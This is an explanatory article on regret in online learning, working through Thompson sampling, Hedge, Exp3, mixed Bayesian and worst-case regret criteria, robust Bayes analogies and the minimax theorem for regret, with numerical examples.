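# Bayesian and Worst-Case Regret in Online Learning: Thompson Sampling, Hedge and Their Combinations

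## What are regret, Thompson sampling and Hedge?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequential decisions. A learner repeatedly picks an action and gets some feedback on how well it did, so it has to act while it is still learning. A doctor treating one patient after another is in this position, as is a website choosing which advertisement to show next. The standard measure of success is regret, which is how much more reward the learner would have earned by following a benchmark, such as always playing the action that turned out to be best over the whole run.

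Thompson sampling and Hedge are two of the basic methods for keeping regret small. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over what the environment might be like, draws one possibility from it, and plays the action that would be best if that possibility were true. Hedge keeps a score for each action and favours high scores exponentially. The two methods also go with different ways of summing up regret. Bayesian regret is an average over environments, weighted by how plausible each one was at the start. Worst-case regret is the largest value that any allowed environment can produce. (Some criteria mix the two, averaging over one part of the environment and taking the worst case over another.)

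### The repeated game and its benchmarks

The game has N actions and lasts T rounds. In round t, each action a has a reward r_t(a) between 0 and 1. The learner plays an action a_t, possibly chosen at random, and receives r_t(a_t). Much of the literature uses losses instead of rewards, but the game is the same because a loss is one minus the reward.

Regret against the static benchmark compares the learner with the best single action over all rounds:

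max_a Σ_t r_t(a) − Σ_t r_t(a_t)

Regret against the dynamic benchmark compares it with the best action in each round separately:

Σ_t max_a r_t(a) − Σ_t r_t(a_t)

Dynamic regret can be much larger than static regret. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds, the other gives 1 in even rounds, and both give 0 otherwise. Either action alone earns about T/2, while the dynamic benchmark earns T. A learner that picks between them by a fair coin toss each round earns T/2 on average, so its static regret is about zero and its dynamic regret is about T/2. In some environments, no learner can avoid large dynamic regret. If each action's reward is 1 or 0 according to its own fair coin toss each round, every learner earns T/2 on average. The larger of the two rewards averages 3/4 per round, so dynamic regret averages T/4 for every learner. Useful guarantees against the dynamic benchmark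 therefore need some limit on how the environment behaves.

Random payoffs also make the phrase "best action" ambiguous. It can mean the action with the highest average payoff or the action that happened to do best on this particular run. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the difference with N actions that are all fair coins. Every learner has zero regret against the highest average, but an expected regret of roughly √(T ln N / 2) against the luckiest coin, because the best of N random totals is usually above average. Work on random environments usually takes the highest average as its benchmark, while work on adversarial environments takes the best action in hindsight.

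### What the learner sees, and who sets the payoffs

Under full information, the learner sees the payoff of every action after each round. In Seldin's stock market example, an investor can look up how every stock did, including the ones not bought. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. A doctor, for example, sees how a patient responds to the treatment given, but not how the patient would have responded to another. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Bandit feedback forces a trade-off between exploring, which means trying actions to learn about them, and exploiting what already looks good. Full information removes this trade-off because the learner gets the same data whatever it plays.

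The payoffs may come from a fixed random process, or an adversary may choose them. An oblivious adversary fixes all the payoffs before the game starts. An adaptive adversary chooses them during the game and can react to the learner's past moves. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes both adversaries by their memory of the learner's moves, which is zero for the oblivious adversary and unlimited for the adaptive one.

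Even an oblivious adversary can force high regret on a learner that does not randomise. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a short sequence that defeats follow-the-leader, the natural rule of playing whichever action has earned most so far. The example carries over directly to rewards. Suppose there are two actions, the learner settles ties in favour of the first, and the second action earns 1 in odd rounds while the first earns 1 in even rounds. In round one the actions are tied, so the learner plays the first and earns nothing. The second action then leads, so the learner plays it in round two, when only the first earns a reward. The actions are now tied again, and the pattern repeats. After T rounds the learner has earned nothing and one of the actions has earned at least T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. The same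 approach works against any deterministic rule, because an adversary who knows the rule can work out each move in advance. Randomising helps because the adversary, even if it knows the learner's probabilities, must set the rewards before the learner draws an action.

Ordinary regret is harder to interpret when the adversary is adaptive. Suppose the adversary reacts only to the learner's first action. If the learner starts with action A, every action gives a reward of 0 for the rest of the game; if it starts with B, every action gives a reward of 1 from the second round on. A learner that starts with A has zero ordinary regret, because all actions gave the same rewards in the game as it was played, yet playing B throughout would have given it a total reward of T − 1. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that the usual definition is inadequate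 here and proposes policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what a fixed action would have received if the adversary had reacted to that action. The paper proves that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T when the adversary's memory is unlimited, since the learner cannot tell beforehand which first action will lead to low rewards. When the memory is bounded, the paper shows how to convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with sublinear policy regret.

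### Prior and posterior

Thompson sampling needs a probabilistic model of the environment. The model's unknown parameter is written λ. The prior is a probability distribution over λ before any play, and the posterior is that distribution after updating on the observations with Bayes' rule.

In a small example, a learner has two actions, A and B, and there are two possible environments, each with prior probability 1/2. In the first, A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4; otherwise the reward is 0. In the second, these probabilities are swapped. The learner plays A and receives 1. That outcome has probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, so the posterior probability of the first is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3. If the learner plays A again and receives 0, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.6, so the odds of the first environment move from 2:1 to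 2:3 and its probability falls to 2/5.

### Thompson sampling, step by step

Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one value of λ from the current posterior.
2. Find the action with the highest expected reward if that value were the truth, and play it.
3. Observe the payoff.
4. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule.

The learner therefore plays each action with the posterior probability that it is the best. After the first success in the example above, it would play A with probability 2/3. A greedy learner, which plays the action with the highest posterior mean, would play A with certainty.

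William Thompson introduced Thompson sampling in 1933 for allocating treatments in medical trials. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) recounts that the method remained obscure until studies around 2010 reported strong results in practice. The paper also stresses that the method is a heuristic. It draws a single sample and acts greedily on it, without planning ahead or working out which experiment would be worth most later.

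In the textbook version of Thompson sampling, payoffs are 0 or 1 and each action has its own unknown success probability θ. The natural prior is the beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α+β). After each choice, only the chosen action's distribution is updated, with a success adding one to α and a failure adding one to β. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts every action at Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, and points to a simple extension that handles payoffs anywhere between 0 and 1.

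Suppose A gives rewards of 1, 1 and 0 in the first three rounds, and B gives 0, 0 and 1. The draws below are invented, but everything else follows from the rules.

| Round | Belief about A | Belief about B | Chance of playing A | Draws for A and B | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.62, 0.35 | A | 1 |
| 2 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.48, 0.71 | B | 0 |
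| 3 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.83 | 0.80, 0.22 | A | 0 |

After round three, the belief about A is Beta(2, 2), and the chance of playing A in round four drops to 0.70. The learner has earned 1. Playing the best single action, A, every round would have earned 2, and the dynamic benchmark earned 3, so the static regret is 1 and the dynamic regret is 2. The method explores by sampling from its beliefs. In round two the learner tried B although A looked better, since B's distribution was still wide and a high draw was quite likely. Under full information, the learner would update its beliefs about both actions every round.

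Thompson sampling draws a success probability for each action from the posterior. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, warn against the common misreading that it draws a payoff of 0 or 1. The same tutorial shows why drawing from the posterior beats taking its mean, as a greedy learner does. In ten thousand simulated runs with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the greedy learner sometimes settled permanently on a poor action. If the worst action succeeds in its first two trials, its estimated rate rises well above the 0.5 estimate for untried actions, then settles near 0.7, so the greedy learner never tries the others.

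### Hedge, step by step

Hedge is a method for the full-information setting. Freund and Schapire named it, and Seldin traces the idea to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. The user sets one parameter, the learning rate η > 0.

1. Give every action the weight 1.
2. Play each action with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all weights.
3. Observe the payoffs of all actions.
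4. Multiply the weight of each action a by exp(η · r_t(a)), and go back to step 2.

At the start of round t, an action's weight is the exponential of η times its total past reward, as in *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026). Versions with losses put a minus sign in the exponent and produce the same probabilities, because replacing each reward r with a loss of 1 − r multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are normalized. With η near zero, the learner plays almost uniformly in every round, and with a very large η, it behaves like follow-the-leader.

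On the three rounds above with η = 1, Hedge first chooses A with probability 0.50. After round one the weights are 2.72 and 1, so the probability of A rises to 0.73. After round two they are 7.39 and 1, and the probability is 0.88. B gives the reward in round three, so the weights become 7.39 and 2.72 and the probability of A returns to 0.73. The expected reward over the three rounds is 0.50 + 0.73 + 0.12 = 1.35. The best single action earns 2, so the expected static regret is 0.65.

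### The Hedge bound

The proof follows the total weight. Write W_t for the sum of all weights at the start of round t, so that W_1 = N, and write p_t(a) for the probability of playing a. By the update rule,

W_{t+1} / W_t = Σ_a p_t(a) · exp(η · r_t(a))

The right-hand side is the average of exp(ηZ), where Z is the payoff of an action drawn from p_t. Hoeffding's lemma, which Foster and Rakhlin state for any bounded random variable, applies here because Z lies between 0 and 1. It bounds the logarithm of that average by η times the mean of Z plus η²/8. The mean of Z is exactly the learner's expected reward in round t. Let G be the sum of those expected rewards over all rounds. Adding up the logarithms gives

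ln W_{T+1} − ln N ≤ ηG + η²T/8

The total weight is also at least as large as the weight of the best action alone. If that action earned G* in total, then ln W_{T+1} ≥ ηG*. Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by η,

G* − G ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8

The left-hand side is the expected static regret. The first term on the right is the cost of starting with no preference among N actions, and it shrinks as η grows. The second is the cost of reacting too strongly to single rounds, and it grows with η. The sum is smallest when the terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

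expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

For the three-round example with η = 1, the untuned bound is 0.69 + 0.38 = 1.07, compared with the actual regret of 0.65. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the tuned bound is about 107, or roughly one hundredth of a point per round. Increasing the number of actions to 1,000 raises it only to about 186. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states the same bound and also writes Hedge with unequal starting weights, which can represent a prior. Some sources give other constants. Seldin first derives √(2T ln N), using a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's lemma, and leaves the improvement by a factor of two as an exercise.

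The derivation uses no assumption about where the payoffs come from, so the inequality holds for every payoff sequence, averaged only over the learner's own random choices. It also holds against an adversary that reacts to earlier moves, provided that the adversary fixes each round's payoffs before the learner draws an action, but in that case it bounds only ordinary regret, not policy regret. Tuning η requires knowing T in advance. Seldin gives a version without that requirement, in which the learning rate falls over time as 2√(ln N / t) and the bound rises to √(T ln N).

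No algorithm can do better in general. If a fair coin flip decides each action's outcome in every round, any learner's expected regret against the best action in hindsight approaches √(T ln N / 2) as T and N grow. This matches the upper bound, including the constant, which Seldin calls extremely rare.

Exp3 adapts Hedge to bandit feedback by running it on estimated losses. The estimate for the chosen action is its observed loss divided by the probability of choosing it, and the estimate for every other action is zero. This makes each estimate correct on average. Seldin proves that Exp3's expected regret against an oblivious adversary is at most √(2TN ln N). This bound is larger than Hedge's by a factor of about √N because the learner observes only one loss per round instead of all N.

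### Two different starting points

In the examples above, Thompson sampling and Hedge both reduce the past to running totals for each action. They justify choosing the next action from those totals in different ways.

The justification for Thompson sampling depends on a probabilistic model. Bayes' rule requires a prior and a probability for each observation under each value of λ. The beta version, for instance, assumes that each action has a fixed success rate and that rounds are independent given those rates. The standard analysis averages regret over the prior, and Foster and Rakhlin emphasise that the learner must know this prior. If the environment is drawn from it, the posterior probabilities are correct, and playing an action with the probability that it is best has a definite meaning. A learner can still follow the same steps when the payoffs come from somewhere else, but its posterior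 probabilities no longer describe anything in the environment, and a guarantee would need a separate argument.

Hedge updates its weights so that their total is tied to both the learner's reward and the best action's reward, and the weights do not represent beliefs. The proof requires only that payoffs stay within a known range and that the learner's draw stays hidden until the payoffs are set. However, the learner cannot use a good model even if it has one, at least when it starts from equal weights.

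## How can a prior and a worst case be put into one criterion?

The standard analysis of Thompson sampling averages over environments, while the Hedge bound covers every payoff sequence. Some problems call for averaging over one unknown and guarding against the worst case in another. *Bayesian adversarial multi-node bandit for optimal smart grid protection against cyber attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid operator who can send a defence team to one of N nodes each day. Each node suffers cyber attacks at a fixed but unknown average rate, and the operator has a prior over these rates. The damage from one attack changes daily with the load, the energy price and the power plants in use. The paper lets an adversary choose this damage and assigns no probabilities to it.

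Here the parameter λ is the list of attack rates, and c is the adversary's sequence of daily costs. A policy π is the learner's rule for turning past observations into a choice. Its expected regret under λ and c is R(π; λ, c), where the expectation is over the learner's random draws and any noise in the payoffs. Each policy has one expected regret for every pair of λ and c, and a criterion reduces these to a single number.

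### Four criteria

Write E_λ for the average over the prior and sup_c for the largest value over all allowed sequences. The four natural criteria are:

- Bayesian regret: E_λ E_c R(π; λ, c)
- Uninformed-adversary regret: sup_c E_λ R(π; λ, c)
- Bayesian sup regret: E_λ sup_c R(π; λ, c)
- Worst-case regret: sup_λ sup_c R(π; λ, c)

Bayesian regret requires a probability distribution for c as well as for λ, and here the two are independent. Under uninformed-adversary regret, the adversary knows the policy and the prior but must choose one sequence without knowing λ. Under Bayesian sup regret, λ comes from the prior, and the adversary then picks the worst sequence for that λ. Worst-case regret uses no prior. In every case, the adversary fixes its sequence before the learner makes any random draw.

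Xu and colleagues coined the name "Bayesian sup regret" and built an algorithm, Thompson-Hedge, to keep it small. Their adversary has a variation budget V_T. The largest change in any node's cost from one day to the next, summed over all days, may not exceed V_T, and the supremum is taken only over cost sequences that meet this limit.

For any fixed policy, each criterion in the list is at most the next. The proof takes three steps.

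1. For each sequence c, let g(c) be the regret averaged over λ. Bayesian regret is an average of g, and uninformed-adversary regret is its largest value. An average cannot exceed the largest value.
2. Take any sequence c′. For every λ, R(π; λ, c′) ≤ sup_c R(π; λ, c). Averaging both sides over λ gives E_λ R(π; λ, c′) ≤ E_λ sup_c R(π; λ, c). The right-hand side does not depend on c′, so it also bounds the largest value of the left-hand side, which is uninformed-adversary regret.
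3. Bayesian sup regret is the average over λ of sup_c R(π; λ, c), and worst-case regret is the largest value of the same quantity.

Step 1 relies on λ and c being independent. If costs tended to be high where attacks were frequent, the average over λ and c could exceed uninformed-adversary regret, but not Bayesian sup regret.

The ordering holds for every policy, so it also holds for the smallest regret achievable under each criterion. An upper bound on worst-case regret is therefore an upper bound on the other three. Xu and colleagues use this to apply an existing worst-case bound for an Exp3-type algorithm to Bayesian sup regret. A proof that every policy does badly for some λ does not give a lower bound on Bayesian sup regret, because such values of λ may be rare under the prior. A lower bound on Bayesian sup regret needs hard sequences for a substantial share of the prior, and Xu and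 colleagues state that a known lower bound holds for every parameter.

### A one-round example

A game with one round and two actions is enough to separate the criteria. With probability 0.9 only action 1 can pay, and otherwise only action 2 can. The adversary switches on exactly one action. An action pays 1 if it can pay and is switched on, and 0 otherwise. The learner plays action 1 with probability p, which gives these regrets:

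| | Adversary switches on action 1 | Adversary switches on action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only action 1 can pay (probability 0.9) | 1 − p | 0 |
| Only action 2 can pay (probability 0.1) | 0 | p |

The zeros are cases in which neither action pays, so the learner has missed nothing. For Bayesian regret, let a fair coin decide which action the adversary switches on. The criteria then give:

| Criterion | Regret | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
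|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.45 − 0.4p | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Uninformed adversary | larger of 0.9(1 − p) and 0.1p | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Bayesian sup | 0.9 − 0.8p | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Worst case | larger of 1 − p and p | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The best choice is p = 1 for Bayesian regret (0.05), p = 0.9 against an uninformed adversary (0.09), p = 1 for Bayesian sup regret (0.1) and p = 0.5 for worst-case regret (0.5).

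With a fair coin, the learner plays the action that is more likely to pay. An uninformed adversary can exploit this. If the learner always plays action 1, the adversary switches on action 2, and the learner misses a reward whenever action 2 can pay. Playing action 2 a tenth of the time lowers the regret from 0.1 to 0.09. Playing it more often raises the regret, because the adversary then switches on action 1. If the learner plays action 1 with probability p = 0.8, for example, the regret is 0.18.

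An informed adversary can cause regret only by switching on the action that can give a reward, and it does so whatever p is. The learner therefore gains nothing from being unpredictable. Its regret is the probability of picking the wrong action, so it should always pick the one more likely to be right. In this game, the learner randomises less against the stronger adversary. Worst-case regret ignores the prior probability of 0.9, so the two possibilities are symmetric and the learner does best to pick each action with probability 1/2.

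Thompson sampling would play p = 0.9 here, the prior probability that action 1 can pay. Matching the prior in this way is optimal against an uninformed adversary for any probability q that action 1 can pay, because setting q(1 − p) equal to (1 − q)p gives p = q. However, its Bayesian sup regret is 0.18, when 0.1 is achievable. Because the game has only one round, this example doesn't show how well Thompson sampling learns.

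It also matters that the criteria use regret rather than reward. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that under a single prior, minimising Bayesian regret is the same as maximising expected payoff, because the benchmark's payoff does not depend on the decision rule. With several priors, the benchmark's payoff differs from one prior to another, and the two goals can conflict. In the example, an uninformed adversary minimising the learner's reward leaves it with the smaller of 0.9p and 0.1(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.1, which is almost the reverse of the choice based on regret. An informed adversary can hold the reward at zero for every p, so a criterion based on reward cannot distinguish between values of p.

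### The criteria as sets of priors

Statisticians have studied similar criteria under the name robust Bayes, or Γ-minimax. They take a decision rule's average result under each prior in a set Γ and judge the rule by the worst of these averages. As *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes, a set with one prior gives the ordinary Bayesian criterion, and the set of all priors gives the minimax criterion.

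The four criteria correspond to four sets of joint priors on λ and c. Bayesian regret uses one joint prior. Uninformed-adversary regret allows any distribution for c that is independent of λ. Bayesian sup regret keeps the prior on λ but lets c depend on λ in any way, and worst-case regret allows every joint prior. Each set contains the one before it, and enlarging a set cannot lower the worst result in it, so this proves the ordering again.

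Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, use the same mixture of average and worst case in econometrics and trace the idea to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. In one example, a planner must decide whether to offer job training to a new population, given trials in other populations. The trials reveal the effects in those populations but only bound the effect in the new one. The planner averages over the quantities the data can reveal and takes the worst case within the bounds. Christensen and colleagues show that, for any given decision, the resulting value equals the worst average over all joint priors that share the fixed prior on those quantities. The worst such prior puts all its weight on the most harmful value within the bounds. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) finds a worst prior of the same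 form in a related problem and uses Hedge to compute an approximately optimal rule.

Christensen and colleagues also give a reason for treating the two unknowns differently. More data will correct a poor prior on a learnable quantity, but no amount of data will change a prior on where the effect lies within its bounds, so the decision would always depend on that prior. The same reasoning supports Bayesian sup regret when the learner can estimate a fixed λ but cannot reliably predict future values of c from past ones.

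The analogy is limited because, in the econometric model, the distribution of the data does not depend on what nature chooses within the bounds. In a repeated game, the learner's observations often include the adversary's choices, and an informed adversary's choices can depend on λ. In the one-round example, a learner who later saw which action the informed adversary had switched on would know λ exactly. A posterior computed as if c were independent of λ would leave out this evidence.

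In robust Bayes, the best rule can also depend on whether nature chooses before or after the data arrive. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases for a policy maker who has the result of an experiment. In an example worked out from its formulas, the policy's true effect in the experiment is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimate has a standard error of 2, and the effect in the target population may differ from the experimental one by up to 2. If nature chooses the target effect before the data arrive, the best rule is to adopt the policy exactly when the estimate is positive. If nature chooses afterwards, the best rule is to adopt it with probability 3/4 after a positive estimate and 1/4 after a negative one.

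The probability of 3/4 balances the regret from two possible mistakes. When the experimental effect is +1, the target effect may be anywhere from −1 to +3. Adopting with probability a gives an expected regret of 3(1 − a) if the target effect is +3 and a if it is −1, and these are equal at a = 3/4. Before the data arrive, the decision is already partly random because the estimate is noisy. An effect of +1 produces a positive estimate only about 69% of the time, so randomising further would move the chance of adoption further below 3/4. Bayesian sup regret, as Xu and colleagues define it, falls under the first case because the adversary fixes its sequence before play.

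### Which order fits which problem?

The order in which to take the average and the worst case depends on whether the process that produces c can respond to λ. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, list applications of both kinds. In one, a doctor discovers some characteristic of each patient only after giving the treatment. The order in which patients arrive may follow no known distribution, but it would not normally depend on which drug works best, so uninformed-adversary regret suits this case. The paper also mentions intruders trying to enter a computer system and bots that click fraudulently on advertisements. An attacker who has studied the system may know its weak points better than the defender does, and Bayesian sup regret is then the safer measure. In a small game from the same paper, an opponent who knows the payoffs makes Thompson sampling's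 regret grow linearly with T.

The electricity grid is a less clear case. Xu and colleagues attribute the costs to "adversarial factors from the nature" and calculate them from load, generation and price data, not from the attack rates. The attackers might know λ, but they do not set c. Uninformed-adversary regret therefore seems to fit the application as stated, and Bayesian sup regret seems more cautious than necessary. A bound on Bayesian sup regret still applies, but the policy that minimises it may not be the best one for the problem, as in the choice between p = 1 and p = 0.9.

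Many adversaries know only part of what there is to know about λ. Suppose the adversary in the one-round example gets a hint about which action can pay, and the hint is right with probability h, where h is at least 1/2. At p = 0.9, the adversary's best strategy is to follow the hint, and the learner's regret is 0.18h. This is 0.09 for a useless hint (h = 1/2), the same as with an uninformed adversary, 0.144 for a hint that is right 80% of the time, and 0.18 for a perfect hint. In a long game, an adversary that starts out uninformed may also learn λ by watching the payoffs, and a guarantee against a sequence fixed without knowledge of λ does not cover that case.

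Averaging over λ can hide a bad result for a rare parameter. Playing p = 1 has a Bayesian sup regret of 0.1, but the regret is 1 if only action 2 can give a reward. That may be acceptable to someone who uses the same policy on many systems drawn from the prior. Someone with a single system and no credible prior has more reason to use worst-case regret. A learner who partly trusts the prior needs criteria that let the prior vary.

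### Different benchmarks under the same name

Regret also depends on the benchmark, so two papers can combine averages and worst cases in the same way and still measure different things. Besides the static and dynamic benchmarks, work on games uses the equilibrium value, which is the highest average payoff per round that a player who knows the payoffs can guarantee against every opponent.

Suppose a learner and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the learner earns 1 when the choices match and 0 otherwise. The equilibrium value is 1/2, which the learner can secure by tossing a fair coin. Over 100 rounds, the opponent plays heads 75 times and tails 25 times.

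| Benchmark | Benchmark's reward | Regret of always playing heads | Expected regret of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium value | 50 | −25 | 0 |
| Best fixed action | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Best action in each round | 100 | 25 | 50 |

The benchmarks have the same order in every such game. The opponent's choices over the whole run form a mixture of its actions, and against any mixture at least one fixed action earns at least the equilibrium value on average. Choosing the best action in each round earns at least as much as any fixed action. An upper bound on dynamic regret therefore also bounds static regret, which in turn bounds regret against the equilibrium value. The fair coin example shows that the reverse implications fail.

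Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, criticise the equilibrium benchmark used by O'Donoghue and colleagues because regret against it can be negative. A learner that exploits a weak opponent and one that only breaks even can both satisfy the same bound. Li and colleagues instead use the best fixed action in hindsight. Their objection is strongest when opponents are weak. Against an opponent that knows the payoffs and always plays its best response, no learner can expect to beat the equilibrium value, so earning less than that is a meaningful loss.

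Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, use the best action in each period and average over a prior on the whole changing environment. The main definitions compare as follows:

| Work | Benchmark | Average over | Worst case over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Best node in each round | Attack rates | Cost sequences within the variation budget |
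| O'Donoghue and colleagues, Bayesian | Equilibrium value | Payoff matrices | Not part of the definition |
| O'Donoghue and colleagues, worst case | Equilibrium value | None | Payoff matrices |
| Li and colleagues | Best fixed action | Not part of the definition | Opponent's action sequences |
| Min and Russo | Best action in each period | Whole environment, including its changes | None |

These differences make it risky to compare growth rates alone. Hedge's static regret grows no faster than √T, while Min and Russo cite bounds of order V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for dynamic regret in drifting environments. The second rate is at least as large when V_T ≥ 1, but dynamic regret uses a harder benchmark, so the larger rate does not show that the algorithms are worse. Min and Russo also state their own results per period, so readers need to multiply them by T to compare them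 with cumulative bounds.

O'Donoghue and colleagues define Bayesian regret by averaging over the payoff matrix, but they do not specify what the opponent knows. Their proof for the K-learning algorithm assumes that the opponent's strategy in each round depends only on the history both players have seen. This rules out an opponent that knows the matrix from the start, so the proof does not by itself bound Bayesian sup regret.

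## When is worst-case regret the same as Bayesian regret?

For any fixed policy, Bayesian regret is at most worst-case regret, and the gap between them can be large. The gap closes when the learner picks the best policy and the prior is the hardest one possible. Write e for a complete environment and ν for a prior over complete environments. The minimax theorem for regret states that

min_π max_e R(π; e) = max_ν min_π E_{e∼ν} R(π; e)

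The left-hand side is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. The right-hand side is the Bayesian regret of a learner who knows the prior and responds to it as well as possible, maximised over priors. A prior that attains this maximum is called least favourable. An environment here fixes everything outside the learner's control, so in the electricity grid problem it would include the attack rates λ and the cost sequence c.

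One half of the theorem needs no further conditions. A policy's Bayesian regret never exceeds its worst-case regret, so the best Bayesian regret under any prior is a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every policy. The other half is less obvious. If for every prior there is some learner whose Bayesian regret is at most B, even a different learner for each prior, then there is a single policy whose regret is at most B, or as close to B as desired, in every environment.

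### The finite case

*Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014) derives the theorem for a finite game from von Neumann's theorem on two-player zero-sum games. Suppose there are two actions and four rounds. In each round exactly one action has reward 1, and the learner then sees which one. There are 2⁴ = 16 environments. A deterministic policy names an action for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible histories, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies.

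The regret of every plan in every environment forms a table with 32,768 rows, one for each plan, and 16 columns, one for each environment. A learner that randomises picks a distribution over rows, and a prior is a distribution over columns. Expected regret is linear in each distribution when the other is fixed. By von Neumann's theorem, for any such table, the minimum over row distributions of the maximum expected regret over column distributions equals the maximum over column distributions of the minimum expected regret over row distributions.

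The theorem about regret follows from this and two further facts. First, once the learner has fixed its distribution over rows, no mixture of columns is worse than the worst single column, so the minimum of the maximum is ordinary worst-case regret. Second, a policy that randomises afresh each round produces the same results as one that draws a complete plan before the game starts, so distributions over rows cover every policy.

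### Conditions for larger games

The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many actions and environments. One example is a one-round game in which the learner names a whole number n, the environment is a whole number m, and the reward is 1 if n ≥ m and 0 otherwise. For any prior on m, the learner can make its Bayesian regret arbitrarily small by naming a large enough number, so the right-hand side of the theorem is 0. But for any distribution over n, the probability that m exceeds n approaches 1 as m grows, so every policy has worst-case regret 1.

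General versions of the theorem rule out such cases in different ways. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) require only a finite number of actions. The payoffs and feedback can be of any kind, and each prior in their theorem puts weight on finitely many payoff sequences. They prove that the set of distributions over plans is compact, which roughly means that no sequence of distributions can escape to infinity as the numbers do in the example. Sion's generalisation of von Neumann's theorem then applies. In *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) put the conditions on the environment instead. The set of parameter values must be compact, and the regret must be bounded and vary continuously with the parameter.

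Min and Russo prove a version for dynamic regret under strict finiteness conditions. Each environment is a sequence of parameters from a restricted family, so the theorem can include a limit on how much the environment changes.

The theorem also requires a benchmark that does not depend on the prior, though it may depend on the environment. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves the theorem for ordinary Bayesian regret in finite problems where actions also change the state of the environment. It then shows that the theorem can fail if the benchmark is instead the best policy for someone who knows only the prior. A learner who knows the prior can match this benchmark exactly, so the right-hand side is zero, but the left-hand side is positive whenever two of the environments have no optimal policy in common.

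### Two experts

In the full-information setting, researchers often call the actions experts, because the learner decides each round whose advice to follow. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and a fair coin flip each round decides which one wins and earns 1, while the other earns 0. Whatever the learner does, it picks the winner with probability 1/2, so its expected reward over T rounds is T/2.

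If D is the difference between the experts' totals after T rounds, the better expert has earned T/2 + |D|/2. Every learner's expected regret is therefore half the average of |D|. After three rounds, for example, |D| is 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, which gives an average of 1.5 and an expected regret of 3/4.

| Rounds T | Average of \|D\| | Expected regret of every learner |
|---|---|---|
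| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| Large T | about √(2T/π) | about √(T/(2π)) |

Expected regret rises only in rounds that start with the experts tied. If one expert is ahead, its total and the learner's both grow by 1/2 on average in the next round. If the experts are tied, the best total always grows by 1, while the learner gains 1/2 on average. The experts cannot be tied after an odd number of rounds, so expected regret does not change from T = 1 to T = 2 or from T = 3 to T = 4.

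These values are lower bounds on the worst-case regret of every learner. Under fair coin flips, all 2^T sequences of winners are equally likely, and the learner's regret averaged over them is the value in the table. At least one sequence therefore gives regret at least that large. The coin flips are only a way to prove that such a sequence exists, so the bound doesn't require the winners to be random.

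A learner can also achieve these values, so the fair coin is a least favourable prior. In each round, the learner follows each expert with the probability that this expert would finish ahead if fair coins decided the remaining rounds. When T is even, a final tie counts as a win for the expert that led one round earlier. With T = 3, the learner starts by following each expert with probability 1/2. If A wins the first round, the learner follows A with probability 3/4 in the second. In the third round, it follows A with certainty if A also won the second, and with probability 1/2 if B did. The table compares this learner with one that always follows A.

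| Winners of the three rounds | Regret of the matching learner | Regret of always following A |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.75 | 0 |
| AAB | 0.75 | 0 |
| ABA | 0.75 | 0 |
| BAA | 0.75 | 0 |
| ABB | 0.75 | 1 |
| BAB | 0.75 | 1 |
| BBA | 0.75 | 1 |
| BBB | 0.75 | 3 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

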